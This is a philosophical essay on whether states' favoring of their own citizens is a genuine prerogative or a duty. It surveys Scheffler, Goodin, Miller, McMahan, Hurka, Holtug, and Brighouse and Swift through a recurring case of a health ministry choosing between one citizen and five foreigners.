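# Whether a State's Favoring of Its Own Citizens Is a Genuine Prerogative

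## What would it mean for a state's favoring of its citizens to be a prerogative?

Compatriot partiality is the practice of giving the interests of one's own citizens or fellow nationals more weight than the equal interests of foreigners. States do this on a large scale, spending most of their money at home and protecting their citizens even abroad. Most people think this is right, but philosophers disagree about what justifies it, and some doubt that it is justified at all.

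Suppose a health ministry has money for one more program. It can treat a citizen at home who will otherwise die, or fund a clinic abroad and save five people who are just as ill. Most ministries would treat the citizen. Someone who cares only about how many people live will think that choice is wrong. Its defenders might answer that a government is permitted to favor its own citizens, that it is required to, or that sick people everywhere do better when each government looks after its own patients. These answers lead to different conclusions if the case changes, for example if the five foreigners have no working government, or if the ministry could save its citizen only by harming one of the foreigners.

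### Duties and reasons

A general duty is one we have toward every person simply as a person, such as the duty not to assault anyone. A special duty is one we have only toward particular people, such as a doctor's duty to her own patients. Robert Goodin (1988), in *What is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, borrowed the two terms from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and used a contract to show how a special duty can arise where no duty existed before. In his example, Goodin had no duty at all to let a certain man live in a room of his house until they signed a lease.

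An associative duty arises from a relationship or membership itself, without any promise or contract. A common example is a grown daughter's duty to help her aging parents, since she never chose to be their child. In *The ethics of partiality*, a survey of the field, Benjamin Lange (2022) lists compatriots among the people to whom we may have such duties, along with siblings, friends and colleagues. He also distinguishes several things people can mean by calling an associative duty strong. We may have to give up more for a sister than for a stranger. We may have to help the sister first when we cannot help both, even if the stranger's need is more urgent. And her need may sometimes justify harming someone when a stranger's need would not. The health ministry's choice is about whom to help first. Whether its tie to the citizen could also justify harm is more contested.

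There is a similar distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. An agent-relative reason refers back to the person who has it, as in "help my child", while an agent-neutral reason is one that anyone has, as in "help children". The ministry has an agent-neutral reason to save the five, as does every other ministry. If it also has a reason to save the one because he is its own citizen, that reason is agent-relative, and other states' ministries do not share it. Such reasons do not imply that citizens are worth more than foreigners. Jeff McMahan, in *The Limits of National Partiality*, points out that one can believe in the equal worth of all people and still think that how one ought to treat them depends partly on one's relation to them. In his words, the nationalist claims that "we are not all morally equidistant from one another".

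Duties can also be negative or positive. A negative duty is a duty not to harm, such as the duty not to poison a neighbor's well. A positive duty is a duty to help or protect, such as the duty to pull a drowning child from a pond. The ministry's dilemma involves only positive duties, since it harms nobody whichever way it spends. This matters because Goodin found that customary international law broadly puts compatriots first when it comes to help, but often gives foreigners more protection from harm. For example, a government may dam a river that lies wholly inside its territory even if its own citizens downstream lose water, but it may not deprive foreigners of water by damming a river that crosses the border.

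### What a prerogative is

Samuel Scheffler gave the word "prerogative" its technical sense in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He was responding to act-consequentialism, the view that one should rank outcomes from best to worst from an impersonal standpoint and must always bring about the best one available. Scheffler kept the impersonal ranking but rejected the requirement to always bring about the best outcome.

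Scheffler's "agent-centred prerogative" allows each person to give her own interests some extra weight, *M*. Suppose she prefers one outcome but could bring about a better one. Let *D* be how much better it is, and let *S* be how much she would sacrifice to bring it about. She may choose the outcome she prefers as long as *D* is no greater than *M* × *S* for every better outcome she could bring about. If *M* is 10 and she would lose 3 units of well-being by doing the best act, she may decline to do it when the world would be 30 units worse off as a result, but not 31. Scheffler did not fix *M*, and he left open whether some sacrifices are so great that nobody ever has to make them.

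A prerogative is a permission to do less than the impartially best thing for the sake of oneself or those close to one. Nobody has to use it. On Scheffler's view, someone who gives up her own plans to do the most good does nothing wrong and does more than she has to. The permission also has limits. Scheffler considered a cruder arrangement that would free each person from every moral demand half of the time, and rejected it partly because a sadist would then be free to act cruelly during that half.

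According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, a permission of this kind may let you save your own child instead of two strangers, though some philosophers think you have a duty to save your child. A third party who can save either your child or the two strangers does not share the permission and must save the two. It is not obvious which position the health ministry is in. If it stands to the citizen roughly as a parent stands to a child, it may have the permission; if it is more like the third party, it must save the five. Its officials also act for a principal (the person or body an agent acts for) and spend money that is not their own. Scheffler had individuals in mind, so extending the idea to governments requires a further argument.

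### Optional or required, basic or derived

Asking whether a state's favoring of its citizens is a "genuine prerogative" means asking both whether the favoring is optional or required and whether its justification is basic or derived.

If the ministry had only a prerogative to favor its citizen, it could send the money abroad without doing wrong, and doing so might even be admirable. If it had a duty to favor him, sending the money abroad and letting him die would wrong him, and his family would have grounds for complaint. Lange sorts theories of partiality by whether they accept permissions to be partial, duties to be partial, both or neither. Most people accept both. In the case of governments, common sense seems to lean toward duty. McMahan observes that nationalists regard loyalty to fellow nationals as a duty, not an option. A health minister who let a citizen die to save five foreigners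 would have trouble defending the choice as generous.

The justification is basic if the tie among citizens is itself the reason for the favoring, with no further reason behind it. It is derived if it follows from duties that everyone has toward everyone, together with facts about how best to carry them out. Two people can behave identically and differ on this. Scheffler made the point by contrasting his prerogative with an older argument of the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that each man is better able to provide for his own happiness than for other people's because he knows his own desires more intimately. Sidgwick's argument lets people attend mostly to themselves, but only as long as more happiness results. Scheffler's prerogative would stand even where less did. (There are intermediate cases. A duty to compatriots might derive from other special duties, such as a debt of gratitude,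 and it would then be neither basic nor a share of what we owe the whole world.)

Derivations like Sidgwick's tend to explain away the permission to be partial, as Lange notes. If partiality is right because it does the most good, then one ought to be partial whenever it does the most good and ought not to be otherwise, which leaves no choice. Rule-consequentialism offers at least one way around this. It judges acts by the set of rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a set can contain permissions. A derived prerogative is therefore possible, though it is harder to defend than a derived duty.

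The political philosopher David Miller and Goodin hold the two positions that frame much of the debate about compatriots, and they differ mainly over why compatriots have priority. Miller thinks nations are ethically significant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on nationalism summarizes his view as the belief that members of a nation have special duties to one another that they do not have to human beings in general. Goodin thinks a state's duties to its citizens are only "distributed general duties". On his assigned responsibility model, everyone has these duties toward everyone, and the division of the world into states assigns them to particular governments because they are carried out better that way.

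On both views a health ministry ordinarily has a duty to look after its own citizens, and Goodin says bluntly that a government that casts off citizens because they cost too much is shirking its duty. So neither Miller nor Goodin is defending a prerogative in Scheffler's sense, which would be optional. Miller thinks the priority is genuine because it rests on the tie between compatriots itself. Goodin thinks it is not basic, and that it is required while the system of states works but often wrong where the system fails.

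### Nation, state and citizenship

The two accounts can also apply to different people. A state is a government with authority over a territory, and citizenship is a legal status that a state confers. A nation is a people with a shared identity that seeks to govern itself. According to McMahan, members of a nation usually share some mix of language, territory, religion, ancestry and history, though none of these is indispensable, and most adult members must also feel that they form a distinct group and that belonging to it is part of who they are. Nations and states often don't coincide. Many nationalists in Quebec and Scotland want self-government without a sovereign state of their own, and observers disagree about whether the United States is a nation or a state that contains several.

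Goodin says in his opening footnote that, unlike Miller, he will use "state" and "nation" interchangeably, and likewise "citizenship" and "nationality". The distinction matters little to his argument, because he holds that a government is responsible for whomever the system has assigned to it. It matters much more to Miller's, in which the duties follow the nation. For example, a citizen may belong to a minority nation and want to secede, while a man across the border shares the majority's language, history and sense of identity. The health ministry has only the citizen on its register. But if shared nationality is what counts, her claim on the majority may be weaker than her citizenship suggests, and his may be stronger than his lack of citizenship suggests.

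### Three tests

These accounts recommend much the same conduct in ordinary circumstances, so less ordinary cases are more useful than the ministry's original choice for deciding between them.

*Would the reason survive if another agent could do the job better?* Suppose a neighboring country's hospitals would look after the ministry's citizens better than its own do. Goodin compares a government to a lifeguard. Hundreds of people on a beach leave the rescue to her because they would get in each other's way if they all swam out, and her special duty comes wholly from her appointment. Others should let her get on with it unless she is grossly incompetent, in which case they may replace her and her special duty ends. McMahan thinks the ties we care about most are different. He asks whether any parents could suppose that their responsibility for their children is a matter of administrative efficiency,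 and that it would lapse if some other distribution of duties were better for children generally. A mother may hand her sick child to a surgeon, but the test is whether she still has a reason of her own to see that the child does well. If a state has a reason like that toward its citizens, Goodin's model leaves it out.

Suppose that the government of the five people abroad has collapsed. Goodin thinks a government is justified in pressing its own citizens' claims because everyone else is presumed to have a government doing the same. He compares people without one to a hospital patient whom a clerical error has left off every doctor's list, and who therefore becomes the responsibility of the whole staff. In the same way, all states have a residual responsibility toward people whom no state protects. If the priority of citizens derives from such a division of responsibility among states, the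 collapse of a foreign government weakens it. If the priority is basic, the tie to the citizen is just as strong after the collapse, and any change in the verdict has to come from what the five can now claim as human beings.

*May a state help its citizens by harming others?* So far the ministry has only chosen whom to help. Suppose instead that it could save its citizen by testing a dangerous drug on foreigners who have not agreed to take it. McMahan shows that even a parent has less room for partiality in such cases. A father may buy his own child an expensive present when the money would do more good for poorer children, and most people believe that he may save his own child instead of two strangers. But he may not kill an innocent child for organs that would save his own two children. McMahan expects tighter limits among fellow nationals, because their tie is weaker.

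A prerogative with no accompanying duty not to harm others is the hardest to defend against this last test. If you may save your own life when you could have saved two others, and there is no morally important difference between killing and letting die, then you may also kill two others to save yourself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even act-consequentialists forbid that. Anyone who claims a prerogative for states therefore has to say which duties not to harm foreigners come with it.

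## What do defenders of national partiality rest it on?

Those who think the priority of compatriots is basic must explain how a tie between people can be a reason in its own right. Many begin with a general thesis about relationships that Scheffler developed in *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997).

A person can value a relationship instrumentally, for the benefits it brings, as a homeowner might value knowing a good plumber. She values it non-instrumentally if it matters to her apart from those benefits. Scheffler argued that part of valuing a friendship non-instrumentally is seeing the friend's needs as giving one reasons to act that other people's needs do not. If a woman said she treasured her friendship with Tom but saw no more reason to visit him in hospital than to visit any other patient, we would doubt that she valued the friendship at all.

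So far this only describes how things look to the person who values the relationship. A gangster may value his gang and feel that its members have claims on him. Scheffler therefore held that relationships create responsibilities when people have good reason to value them, whether or not they do. A father has responsibilities to his son even if he feels nothing for him, while the gangster may have none to his gang. Abizadeh and Gilabert (2006), in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, report that Scheffler regards such responsibilities as "underived". They need not rest on a promise or general duty, so they are basic in the relevant sense.

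Appealing to relationships supports duties more readily than prerogatives. Scheffler (2004), in *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, compared the reasons people get from their relationships with those they get from their personal projects. He regarded both as legitimate forms of partiality but saw an important asymmetry between them. Someone who gives up writing a novel may regret it but usually wrongs nobody, whereas a friend she abandons in trouble has grounds for complaint. So if compatriots stand in the right kind of relationship, a citizen whose compatriots leave him to die also has grounds for complaint.

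### Miller's alternative to universalism

David Miller had already defended duties to compatriots in 1988, in an article in the same issue of the journal *Ethics* as Goodin's. He observed that almost everyone, including political leaders, behaves as though these duties were obvious. Governments introduce welfare programs for Americans or Britons without hesitating over the people they leave out. Miller thought the view still needed a defense because the most prominent ethical theories tend toward what he called universalism.

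The view Miller called particularism treats memberships and attachments as ethically significant from the start. The fact that a woman is somebody's daughter, colleague or compatriot can directly give her reasons to act. Universalists instead start with people considered apart from their ties to one another. They hold that only general facts about someone, such as that she is hungry or that another person made her a promise, can settle what others owe her. Universalists can still account for special duties to compatriots at a later stage, as Goodin does.

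Particularism allows for national duties but does not show that any exist. People have been attached to many kinds of groups, some of them vicious, and if every attachment created duties, slaveholders would have duties to one another as slaveholders. Miller therefore needed to explain what nations are and how to tell which groups can create duties.

In *On Nationality* (1995), David Miller described a nation as a community whose members believe they belong together and are committed to one another. It extends through history, acts collectively, is connected to a particular territory and differs from its neighbors in its public culture. His 2025 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Nationalism*, starts from the French historian Ernest Renan's 1882 claim that a nation requires a shared legacy of memories and a present wish to go on living together. Miller thinks this is not enough, since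 some religious groups, such as the Amish, have both. Members of a nation must also believe that something politically relevant sets them apart from their neighbors, and although they may exaggerate the difference, the belief can't be wholly false. He also thinks that wanting self-government is not enough, because if it were, a vote for independence would settle whether Texas is a nation.

Like McMahan, Miller treats no single trait as essential. This helps his later argument because it lets immigrants and minorities join a nation and change what belonging to it means.

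### Three conditions

Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, argues that group membership can create special duties only if the group has intrinsic value and is not inherently unjust, and if the duties are integral to the relationship among its members.

A relationship has intrinsic value, in Miller's sense, if taking part in it makes people's lives go better apart from any further benefits, as friendship does. A well-run country gives its members courts and hospitals, but these are instrumental benefits that a competent foreign administration might supply equally well. Miller thinks that taking an active part in a community that has produced such goods over generations is valuable in itself. He connects this with self-determination, the ability of a people to decide the terms on which they live together. He discusses the argument that people want the groups they help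 to control to be free from outside interference, much as they want to control their own lives. Critics reply that one person among many millions controls very little. Miller grants that the case for the intrinsic value of self-determination is more open to challenge than the instrumental case, which is that a group usually knows better than outsiders what it wants. This concession is significant because he also says that national partiality can be justified only if nationality has intrinsic value.

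The condition that the duties be integral excludes many groups that people enjoy belonging to. People who love the same composer may enjoy each other's company without owing each other help in hard times. Friends do owe each other that help, and someone who never gave it would not be much of a friend. Miller thinks nations are like friendships in this respect. Compatriots who recognized no special duties to one another might still share a language and a taste in food, but they would no longer form what he calls an ethical community, and he thinks they would struggle to sustain joint projects such as democracy and social justice.

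A group cannot create duties merely by believing in them, because Miller also requires that it have intrinsic value and not be inherently unjust. His own example is the Ku Klux Klan, whose members may feel intensely loyal to one another but acquire no duties that way. He distinguishes groups that are unjust by their very nature from valuable groups that may act unjustly. A family can cheat its neighbors, for example, but we still think the parents have duties to their children. Miller puts nations in the same class as families.

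Some critics class nations with the Klan because every nation claims a right to keep outsiders away from the resources in its territory, even when the outsiders suffer severe harm as a result. Miller replies that this begs the question, because the dispute is about whether nations may give some priority to their own members. His reply is fair, but it also works against him. If we can't say whether such exclusion is unjust until we know what justice requires between nations, we also can't yet say that nations meet the condition of not being unjust. Abizadeh and Gilabert press a related point against Scheffler. They accept that some relationships have non-instrumental value but deny that any relationship has it unconditionally, and they think special responsibilities arise only where the relationship respects certain moral limits. On their view, special responsibilities do not really conflict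 with equal concern for all people.

Like Miller, the Israeli political theorist Yael Tamir held in *Liberal Nationalism* (1993) that membership in a nation creates associative duties, but she gave individual choice a larger role. People can reflect on the national identity they grew up with, and some leave it for another. Her nationalism is also more cultural than Miller's, and a people can have the self-determination she defends without having its own state. Her theory gives less direct support to a government that favors its citizens, since the nation and the government's citizens may be different groups. Her later book, *Why Nationalism* (2019), puts more emphasis on what nationalism can do for equality and democracy.

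### Nationality and citizenship

Miller accepts that citizens owe each other duties of reciprocity. They keep the law and pay taxes, each benefits when the others do so, and each therefore owes the others the same in return. But in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that this leaves out two things that nationality is supposed to explain.

Reciprocity explains what members owe one another once they are cooperating, but not why a group may set up an exclusive scheme in the first place. A foreigner might ask why they didn't invite her. Miller answers that the members already had a tie that permitted them to cooperate with one another on special terms.

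Strict reciprocity would also entitle each person to get back roughly what she puts in, so someone severely disabled from birth might be entitled to little. People who share a national identity can accept a looser arrangement in which the better-off support those in need without expecting an equivalent return. For Miller, nationality helps to explain both who belongs to the welfare state and why it redistributes as much as it does.

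### How far the priority goes

Miller limits what nations may do to benefit their members. His theory has two levels, with special duties to compatriots on one and duties to all human beings on the other. Each nation must also recognize that others may be loyal to their own members in the same way. In an overview of his book on immigration, *Strangers in Our Midst*, Miller describes his general commitment as "weak" cosmopolitanism. On this view, all human beings have equal moral worth, so a state must respect everyone's human rights. If it denies outsiders a benefit beyond those rights, it must give them relevant reasons. He uses this second requirement to explain why a state may not select economic migrants by race, even if it has no duty to admit any of them.

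Respecting human rights involves several duties, and Miller's 2005 article treats them very differently. He allows no partiality in the duty everyone has not to violate rights by their own actions. A state may not infringe the basic rights of foreigners even to secure large benefits for its own people, so the health ministry could not test a dangerous drug on unwilling foreigners to save its citizen, or even a hundred citizens.

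A state also has a duty to secure the rights of the people in its charge, such as the citizens and foreign refugees in a camp it runs after a flood. It has a further duty to prevent third parties from violating rights, as when a militia threatens two villages and one of them houses engineers from the state's own country. Miller lets the state give extra weight to its members' interests in carrying out both duties. If its soldiers could reach only one village in time, they would have a reason to go to the engineers that they would not have if everyone in danger were a foreigner. The extra weight does not give members absolute priority, and it might not be enough if the other village were much larger.

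The remaining duty is to step in when those responsible for protecting people have failed. Miller regards this duty as comparatively weak and generally ranks it below the requirements of social justice at home.

That ranking has severe consequences for outsiders. In *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, Miller (2007) uses a short list of basic rights that includes life, bodily integrity, basic nutrition and basic health. Social justice at home covers much more, such as fair access to good schools. If the weakest duty generally comes after all of this, a rich state may sometimes improve its schools while people abroad die because their own government has failed them. Miller would point out that somebody else had the responsibility to save them, and that intervening means taxing citizens or sending them into danger. But whose fault it is makes no difference to the people who are dying.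 In the original dilemma, at least, the ministry is weighing lives against lives, and Miller's view would normally let it save the citizen on the assumption that another state is responsible for the five.

States must also deal fairly with outsiders, for instance on trade and the environment. Miller thinks this duty can conflict with social justice at home in ways that no simple priority rule resolves.

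Other philosophers accept special duties but constrain them more tightly. Brian Barry and Kok-Chor Tan hold that duties of justice to all human beings come first, and that people may favor compatriots only within the space these duties leave. That space depends on what global justice requires. If every human being is entitled to equal resources, citizens of rich countries will have little left over for one another. They will have more if justice requires only that everyone have enough. Scheffler raises a related worry, the distributive objection, that special duties among people who are already well off give them a further advantage over those who are not. Bader (2005), replying to liberal nationalists in *Reasonable impartiality and priority for compatriots*, likewise held that the duty to fight poverty and gross global inequality limits associative duties.

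Miller denies that global duties always come first. He thinks that when an essential resource runs short, it can be permissible to meet compatriots' needs before the more urgent needs of foreigners. He also rejects global equality as a goal. *National responsibility and global justice* (Miller 2008), a summary of his 2007 book of the same name, treats the protection of basic human rights as a non-comparative requirement, meaning that each person should have enough for a minimally decent life, however much others have. The person's own state is primarily responsible for securing this.

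He gives two arguments against global equality. The first is that there is no common measure of what should be equal. Within a country, people can decide through politics what counts as health care and how much to spend on it, but he doubts that the whole world could do the same. He doesn't think measuring happiness instead would help, citing a 2007 survey in which 76 percent of Mexicans and 65 percent of Americans reported high life satisfaction, although incomes in the United States were about four times higher. The second is that nations make different choices. If one country pursues growth and another decides against it for environmental reasons, their grandchildren will start life with unequal resources even if the two countries began as equals. Preventing this would mean overriding at least one country's decision.

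### Holtug's challenge

The Danish philosopher Nils Holtug criticized the 2007 book in *The Cosmopolitan Strikes Back* (2011). He defended the familiar argument for global equality that nobody chooses the country of their birth, so nationality is morally arbitrary and should not determine how well people live. Miller answered in a short article that Saylor Academy reprints under the confusing title *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*.

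Miller thinks the argument confuses two meanings of "morally arbitrary". A feature may be arbitrary because the person didn't choose it, or because it is irrelevant to the decision at hand. Nobody chooses their eye color, and it is usually irrelevant to hiring, but a director casting a blue-eyed character has a reason to consider it. So even though people don't choose their nationality, it may still be relevant to what others owe them.

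To get from one to the other, the critic needs a further principle, such as luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unjust when they result from luck and not from people's choices. Miller acknowledges that a luck egalitarian can consistently object to global inequality on these grounds, but he denies that the charge of arbitrariness will move anyone else. He seems right, though this reply only answers an objection. Miller says that for nationalists membership of a nation-state is morally relevant, and whether they are right depends on the three conditions.

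Holtug also argues that if everyone's suffering is equally bad, each of us has a reason of fixed strength to relieve it, whatever our relationship to the sufferer. Miller responds with the case of Ismail, a malnourished man in a refugee camp in Mogadishu whom a donation would feed. Before deciding how strong his reason to donate is, Miller would want to know who caused Ismail's condition, whether others are likely to help, and whether any of them have a special obligation to. This shows that the strength of a reason can vary even when the suffering is the same. But most of these questions would also matter to someone who recognized no national ties. A strict utilitarian would want to know whether others will feed Ismail, because if they will, the money can do more good elsewhere. Miller himself says the case shows only that ties between compatriots might affect how much weight people's needs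 should get.

Holtug allows that special duties might make sense in a small community whose members deal with one another face to face, but objects that compatriots are mostly strangers, since nobody knows more than a tiny fraction of a modern nation. Miller distinguishes an imaginary community from an imagined one. In an imaginary community, people wrongly believe they have something in common. Two French people, for example, would be no more alike than a French person and an Afghan. In an imagined community, the similarities are real, but schools and other institutions have to produce and maintain them. Miller thinks nations are imagined communities and is open about the artifice involved. The cover of his *On Nationality* shows children in Alsace in 1918 learning to think of France rather than Germany as their homeland.

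Miller argues that this artifice's support for democracy and social justice is enough to justify it, as long as all sections of the community can help to revise the national identity. This is hard to square with his insistence in the encyclopedia that partiality requires nationality to be valuable in itself. Perhaps the benefits justify teaching children a national identity, and the identity then creates duties of its own. But if the benefits were the whole justification, the priority of compatriots would be derived from them, and it would weaken wherever some other kind of community supported democracy better. The benefits are also uncertain, since he describes the evidence as mixed on whether national identity makes citizens trust one another more or support redistribution.

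Holtug imagines two children in danger, only one of whom can be saved. He thinks it would be obscene to ask their nationalities before choosing, and just as bad to choose by nationality if the rescuer already knew it. Learning that one child is in poorer health would be different, since that child needs help more urgently. Miller points out that Holtug would presumably let a parent save her own child, so Holtug's objection must be to nationality in particular. Miller suspects that Holtug sees nationality as only a set of shared cultural traits. If Swedes were distinguished only by a love of pickled herring and IKEA furniture, Miller agrees, it would be bizarre to rescue someone for sharing those tastes. But he thinks having a national identity means being committed to other people and expecting them to be committed in return. A Swede who rescues a fellow Swede first is responding to that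 relationship, and he would expect the other man to do the same for him.

Someone can agree with Holtug about the children and still think that a national health service should treat citizens first, so the case doesn't settle what governments may do. Miller's reply also changes the example. He describes a fellow Swede whom the rescuer would expect to follow the same rule, and that sounds like an adult. A four-year-old has not committed herself to anyone and could not be relied on to rescue a Swede in return. If Miller said that she is born into the relationship, as she is born into a family, the rescuer's duty to her would rest on her membership alone.

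## Is a nation the kind of tie that creates special duties?

If the four-year-old's claim on her rescuer rests on membership alone, then shared nationality must be the kind of relation that can support a claim. Most people think parents should favor their own children, and most condemn favoring members of one's own race. In *The justification of national partiality* (1997), the philosopher Thomas Hurka asked which of these national partiality resembles more. He thought the answer required working out which relations make partiality appropriate within a family and then seeing how far they hold within a nation.

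### Shared traits

McMahan argues that a person's compatriots differ from foreigners mainly in that they share her language, religion, customs and so on. He asks whether such similarities can give people a reason to favor one another.

Some likenesses plainly can't. McMahan cites experiments that the psychologist Henri Tajfel described in 1970, in which people estimated how many dots had flashed on a screen. Simply telling people that they belonged to a group who consistently guessed too high was enough to make them favor other members of that group and feel less kindly toward people who guessed too low. This worked even when the information was false. Nobody thinks that overestimating dots creates a moral tie, so McMahan concludes that warm feelings toward fellow members need not even be evidence of one. (A defender of nations might answer that someone who noticed she was favoring overestimators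 would probably be embarrassed and stop, whereas most people go on favoring compatriots after thinking about it.)

Shared values look more promising, as long as they are neither evil nor trivial. McMahan thinks even fans of *Star Trek* have a stronger bond than fans of the Chicago Bulls, because liking the show tends to go with other interests that matter to a person, while a Bulls fan who moves to Houston may soon cheer for the Rockets. Compatriots often share deeper values than these. They also tend to admire one another, since the culture that formed their characters also taught them what to admire.

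McMahan objects that racists make the same argument. They usually treat skin color as a sign of some superior character that members of their race supposedly share, rather than as something that matters in itself. But the members of a race don't all share a character, and many outsiders have whatever virtues the racist has in mind. Racists must therefore favor people either for their skin color, which is a real but insignificant similarity, or for a common character that doesn't exist.

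Nationalists who appeal to a national character face a milder version of the problem. McMahan grants that compatriots are more alike than members of a race, because they grow up in the same culture. But most people join a nation by birth, without screening, and any national character is at best a statistical generalization. If Finns ought to favor one another because Finns are stoical, they have no such reason to favor an excitable Finn and some reason to favor a stoical Korean. If nationalists add that stoicism is a virtue, then Koreans have just as much reason as Finns to favor stoical people, and the reason is agent-neutral.

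McMahan thinks that even if every member of a nation, and nobody else, had some valuable trait, this could at most permit compatriots to favor one another a little. Two philosophers who value rational argument and are good at it may perhaps do each other occasional favors, but they don't have to. If they had a duty to, one of them could hardly escape it by abandoning rational argument for mysticism. Shared values would thus support something closer to a prerogative than to the duty Miller defends.

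Most people accept one kind of racial solidarity, which is solidarity among victims of persecution. McMahan explains it by what other people have done to them. He makes a similar point about deaf Americans, many of whom have a sense of common identity at least as strong as that of most nations. He regards deafness itself as no more morally significant than left-handedness, and he thinks their common exclusion from much of American life justifies their banding together. The same reasoning might justify partiality within a colonized or stateless nation, but not within a rich and secure one.

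Miller quotes McMahan's remark about screening in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and his best answer is that compatriots aren't tied by a shared character. He thinks they are tied by taking part in a community that has lasted for generations, which a Finn can do just as well without being stoical. This lets Miller avoid the comparison with race, but he then has to explain what millions of strangers take part in together.

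### Fair play and gratitude

McMahan thinks compatriots have special duties to one another that come from two sources, neither of which depends on their being alike.

One possible source of special duties among compatriots is fair play, which is much like the reciprocity Miller finds among citizens. McMahan points out, though, that compatriots also cooperate in ways that have little to do with government, such as by keeping a language alive and passing on songs and stories to their children.

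The other is gratitude. A woman owes her nation the language she thinks in, much of the art and literature that shaped her, many of her values, and a good part of the material surroundings that make a decent life possible. McMahan thinks she therefore has a duty to help the nation flourish and to pass on what she received. The nation need not be especially admirable, just as people may owe gratitude to unremarkable parents. If she finds its culture deficient, she might repay the nation by bringing in something better from elsewhere.

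She owes this duty to the nation itself. When it gives her a reason to help a particular compatriot, it does so because helping him contributes to the nation's flourishing, and she helps him as a member of the nation rather than for his own sake. A father, by contrast, owes his duty to his particular child. This is why McMahan denies that duties among compatriots are associative. They arise from what people have done for one another and what they have received, rather than from the relationship, much like the duty to obey the law in traditional theories of political obligation.

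McMahan's account explains why people feel indebted to a country better than it explains why a ministry should treat a patient. The death of one obscure man rarely affects whether a nation flourishes. If gratitude were the ministry's reason for treating him, the ministry would have a stronger reason to treat a celebrated novelist, and most of us would think it outrageous to rank patients that way. McMahan could reply that part of a nation's flourishing is that its members don't abandon each other. That seems right, but it assumes that leaving the man to die would be abandonment, which is the point in dispute. Fair play gives the patient a claim of his own, but only if he has taken part in the cooperation. It also has the same difficulty with people severely disabled from birth that Miller raised against strict reciprocity.

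### Doing good together

Hurka suggested that partiality is appropriate between people who share a history of doing good. Two doctors who have run a village clinic together for twenty years have a reason to look after each other that neither has toward an equally admirable doctor in the next valley. This view avoids McMahan's objections to basing partiality on shared traits, because an outsider may have the same virtues as one's partner without sharing that history, and a partner who takes up mysticism still shares it.

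According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hurka compared relationships by how close the members are and how much good the relationship has produced. Families are closer than nations, but Hurka thought that a country like Canada has produced about as much good as a family, counting what each Canadian gains from the rule of law and from social programs such as medicare, the country's public health insurance.

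Miller objects that these benefits are only instrumental, whereas much of the good in family life can come only from the family. He seems right to press this, because Hurka's own idea was about people who do good together, and we can infer little about who produced a benefit from its size. For example, a premature baby may owe her life to medicare without having done anything for anyone.

The people who have achieved something good together match the population of a country only loosely. Most of the politicians who founded Canadian medicare are dead. A nurse who spent thirty years in Toronto on temporary work permits has contributed more to it than a citizen who grew up in Florida and has never lived in Canada. People also do good together across borders, as the teams that eradicated smallpox did. A theory based on joint achievement would therefore seem to imply many overlapping ties of different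 strengths, with no sharp break at the edge of the nation. A newborn has no history with anyone, so the theory would have to base her ties on what her elders did.

Size alone is a weaker objection. Seglow (2010) points out in *Associative Duties and Global Justice* that most groups we belong to are neither intimate nor anonymous. An employee of a large hospital knows only some of her colleagues, yet whatever duties colleagues have to one another extend to those she has never met. This is possible because institutions give people roles that let them act together without knowing each other, as citizens do when they vote, pay taxes or serve on juries. Seglow thinks that if relationships on the scale of a hospital or a university can have moral value, it is arbitrary to rule out citizenship for being larger. He admits that civic ties are thinner than friendship and that other duties may outweigh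 the ones they create. His examples are also nearly all things that people do as members of a state, so they support duties based on citizenship more than duties based on nationality.

Even a real tie may give someone reason to promote only some of another person's interests. Davis, in a paper on national partiality and war, observes that his reasons to promote a colleague's interests concern only the colleague's work, and only within the working life they share. He has no such reason once the colleague takes another job in the same field. If nationality is similar, we have to ask which interests it covers. The survival of a language and a say in the country's future are obvious candidates. It is less obvious that nationality, rather than membership of a health service, covers a person's need for dialysis.

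### The comparison with the family

In *Legitimate partiality, parents and patriots*, the political philosophers Brighouse and Swift ask what goods a relationship makes possible that people could not get otherwise, and how partial they have to be to each other to enjoy those goods. They had already used this method on parents and children, and they find that nations differ from families in two important ways.

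Children are born helpless. A child benefits from sensing, and later understanding, that particular adults are responsible for meeting her needs, and the adults benefit from having that role. A parent who attended to all children equally could not give any of them this benefit. Adult compatriots do not depend on one another in the same way. Brighouse and Swift allow that national partiality would have a comparable justification if basic order and security required nations, but they doubt that they do.

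Parents and children also love each other when all goes well. Loving someone means caring more about how her life goes than about how a stranger's does, and being the person who makes it go better has a particular value. Brighouse and Swift treat this as a weak consideration even in families, where it depends on the value of the underlying relationship. It is weaker still among compatriots, since most of them have never met.

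Miller says in the encyclopedia that the duties nations create are different from those of family and friendship, though not always weaker. In 1938, E. M. Forster hoped he would have the courage to betray his country rather than his friend. Miller doubts that Forster would have said this two years later about a friend who was passing information to the Luftwaffe. The example is effective, but it doesn't isolate nationality as the source of the duty. A Swiss or Brazilian friend of the informer would also have had a strong reason to turn him in, because he was helping the Nazis kill people.

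Many of the goods Miller associates with nationality seem to come from sharing a political community, which is a difficulty for his view. Brighouse and Swift think this is true of the most plausible candidates, including democracy and social justice. If these goods require a shared national identity, that identity has instrumental value and can justify whatever partiality people need to sustain it. This might include teaching national history in schools, but it would take further argument to show that it includes giving compatriots priority in everything a government does.

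Brighouse and Swift are also puzzled by Miller's idea that people gain something by placing their lives within a project that earlier generations handed down. If the National Health Service is part of what it means to be British, Britons could cite their nationality as a reason to fund it, while members of a nation without such a project could not. How partial people may be would then depend on what their ancestors happened to care about. Brighouse and Swift reject the parallel argument for families. A family may have run a vineyard for five generations, but the value of being a parent doesn't come from that. They add that people can take part in a national project by arguing against it. Someone who tries to persuade her compatriots to give up an old claim to a neighbor's territory is acting as a member of the nation.

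Even if nationality provides a great good that people can enjoy only by favoring one another, Brighouse and Swift point out that it doesn't follow that they may do so. Similarly, family dinners are valuable and parents can't have them with everyone, but parents may not pay for them with their neighbors' money. Other peoples have the same interest in national community, and the money one nation spends on its own people could help another nation sustain itself. Some people lack what they need to stay alive, and the favored group may already hold more than its fair share.

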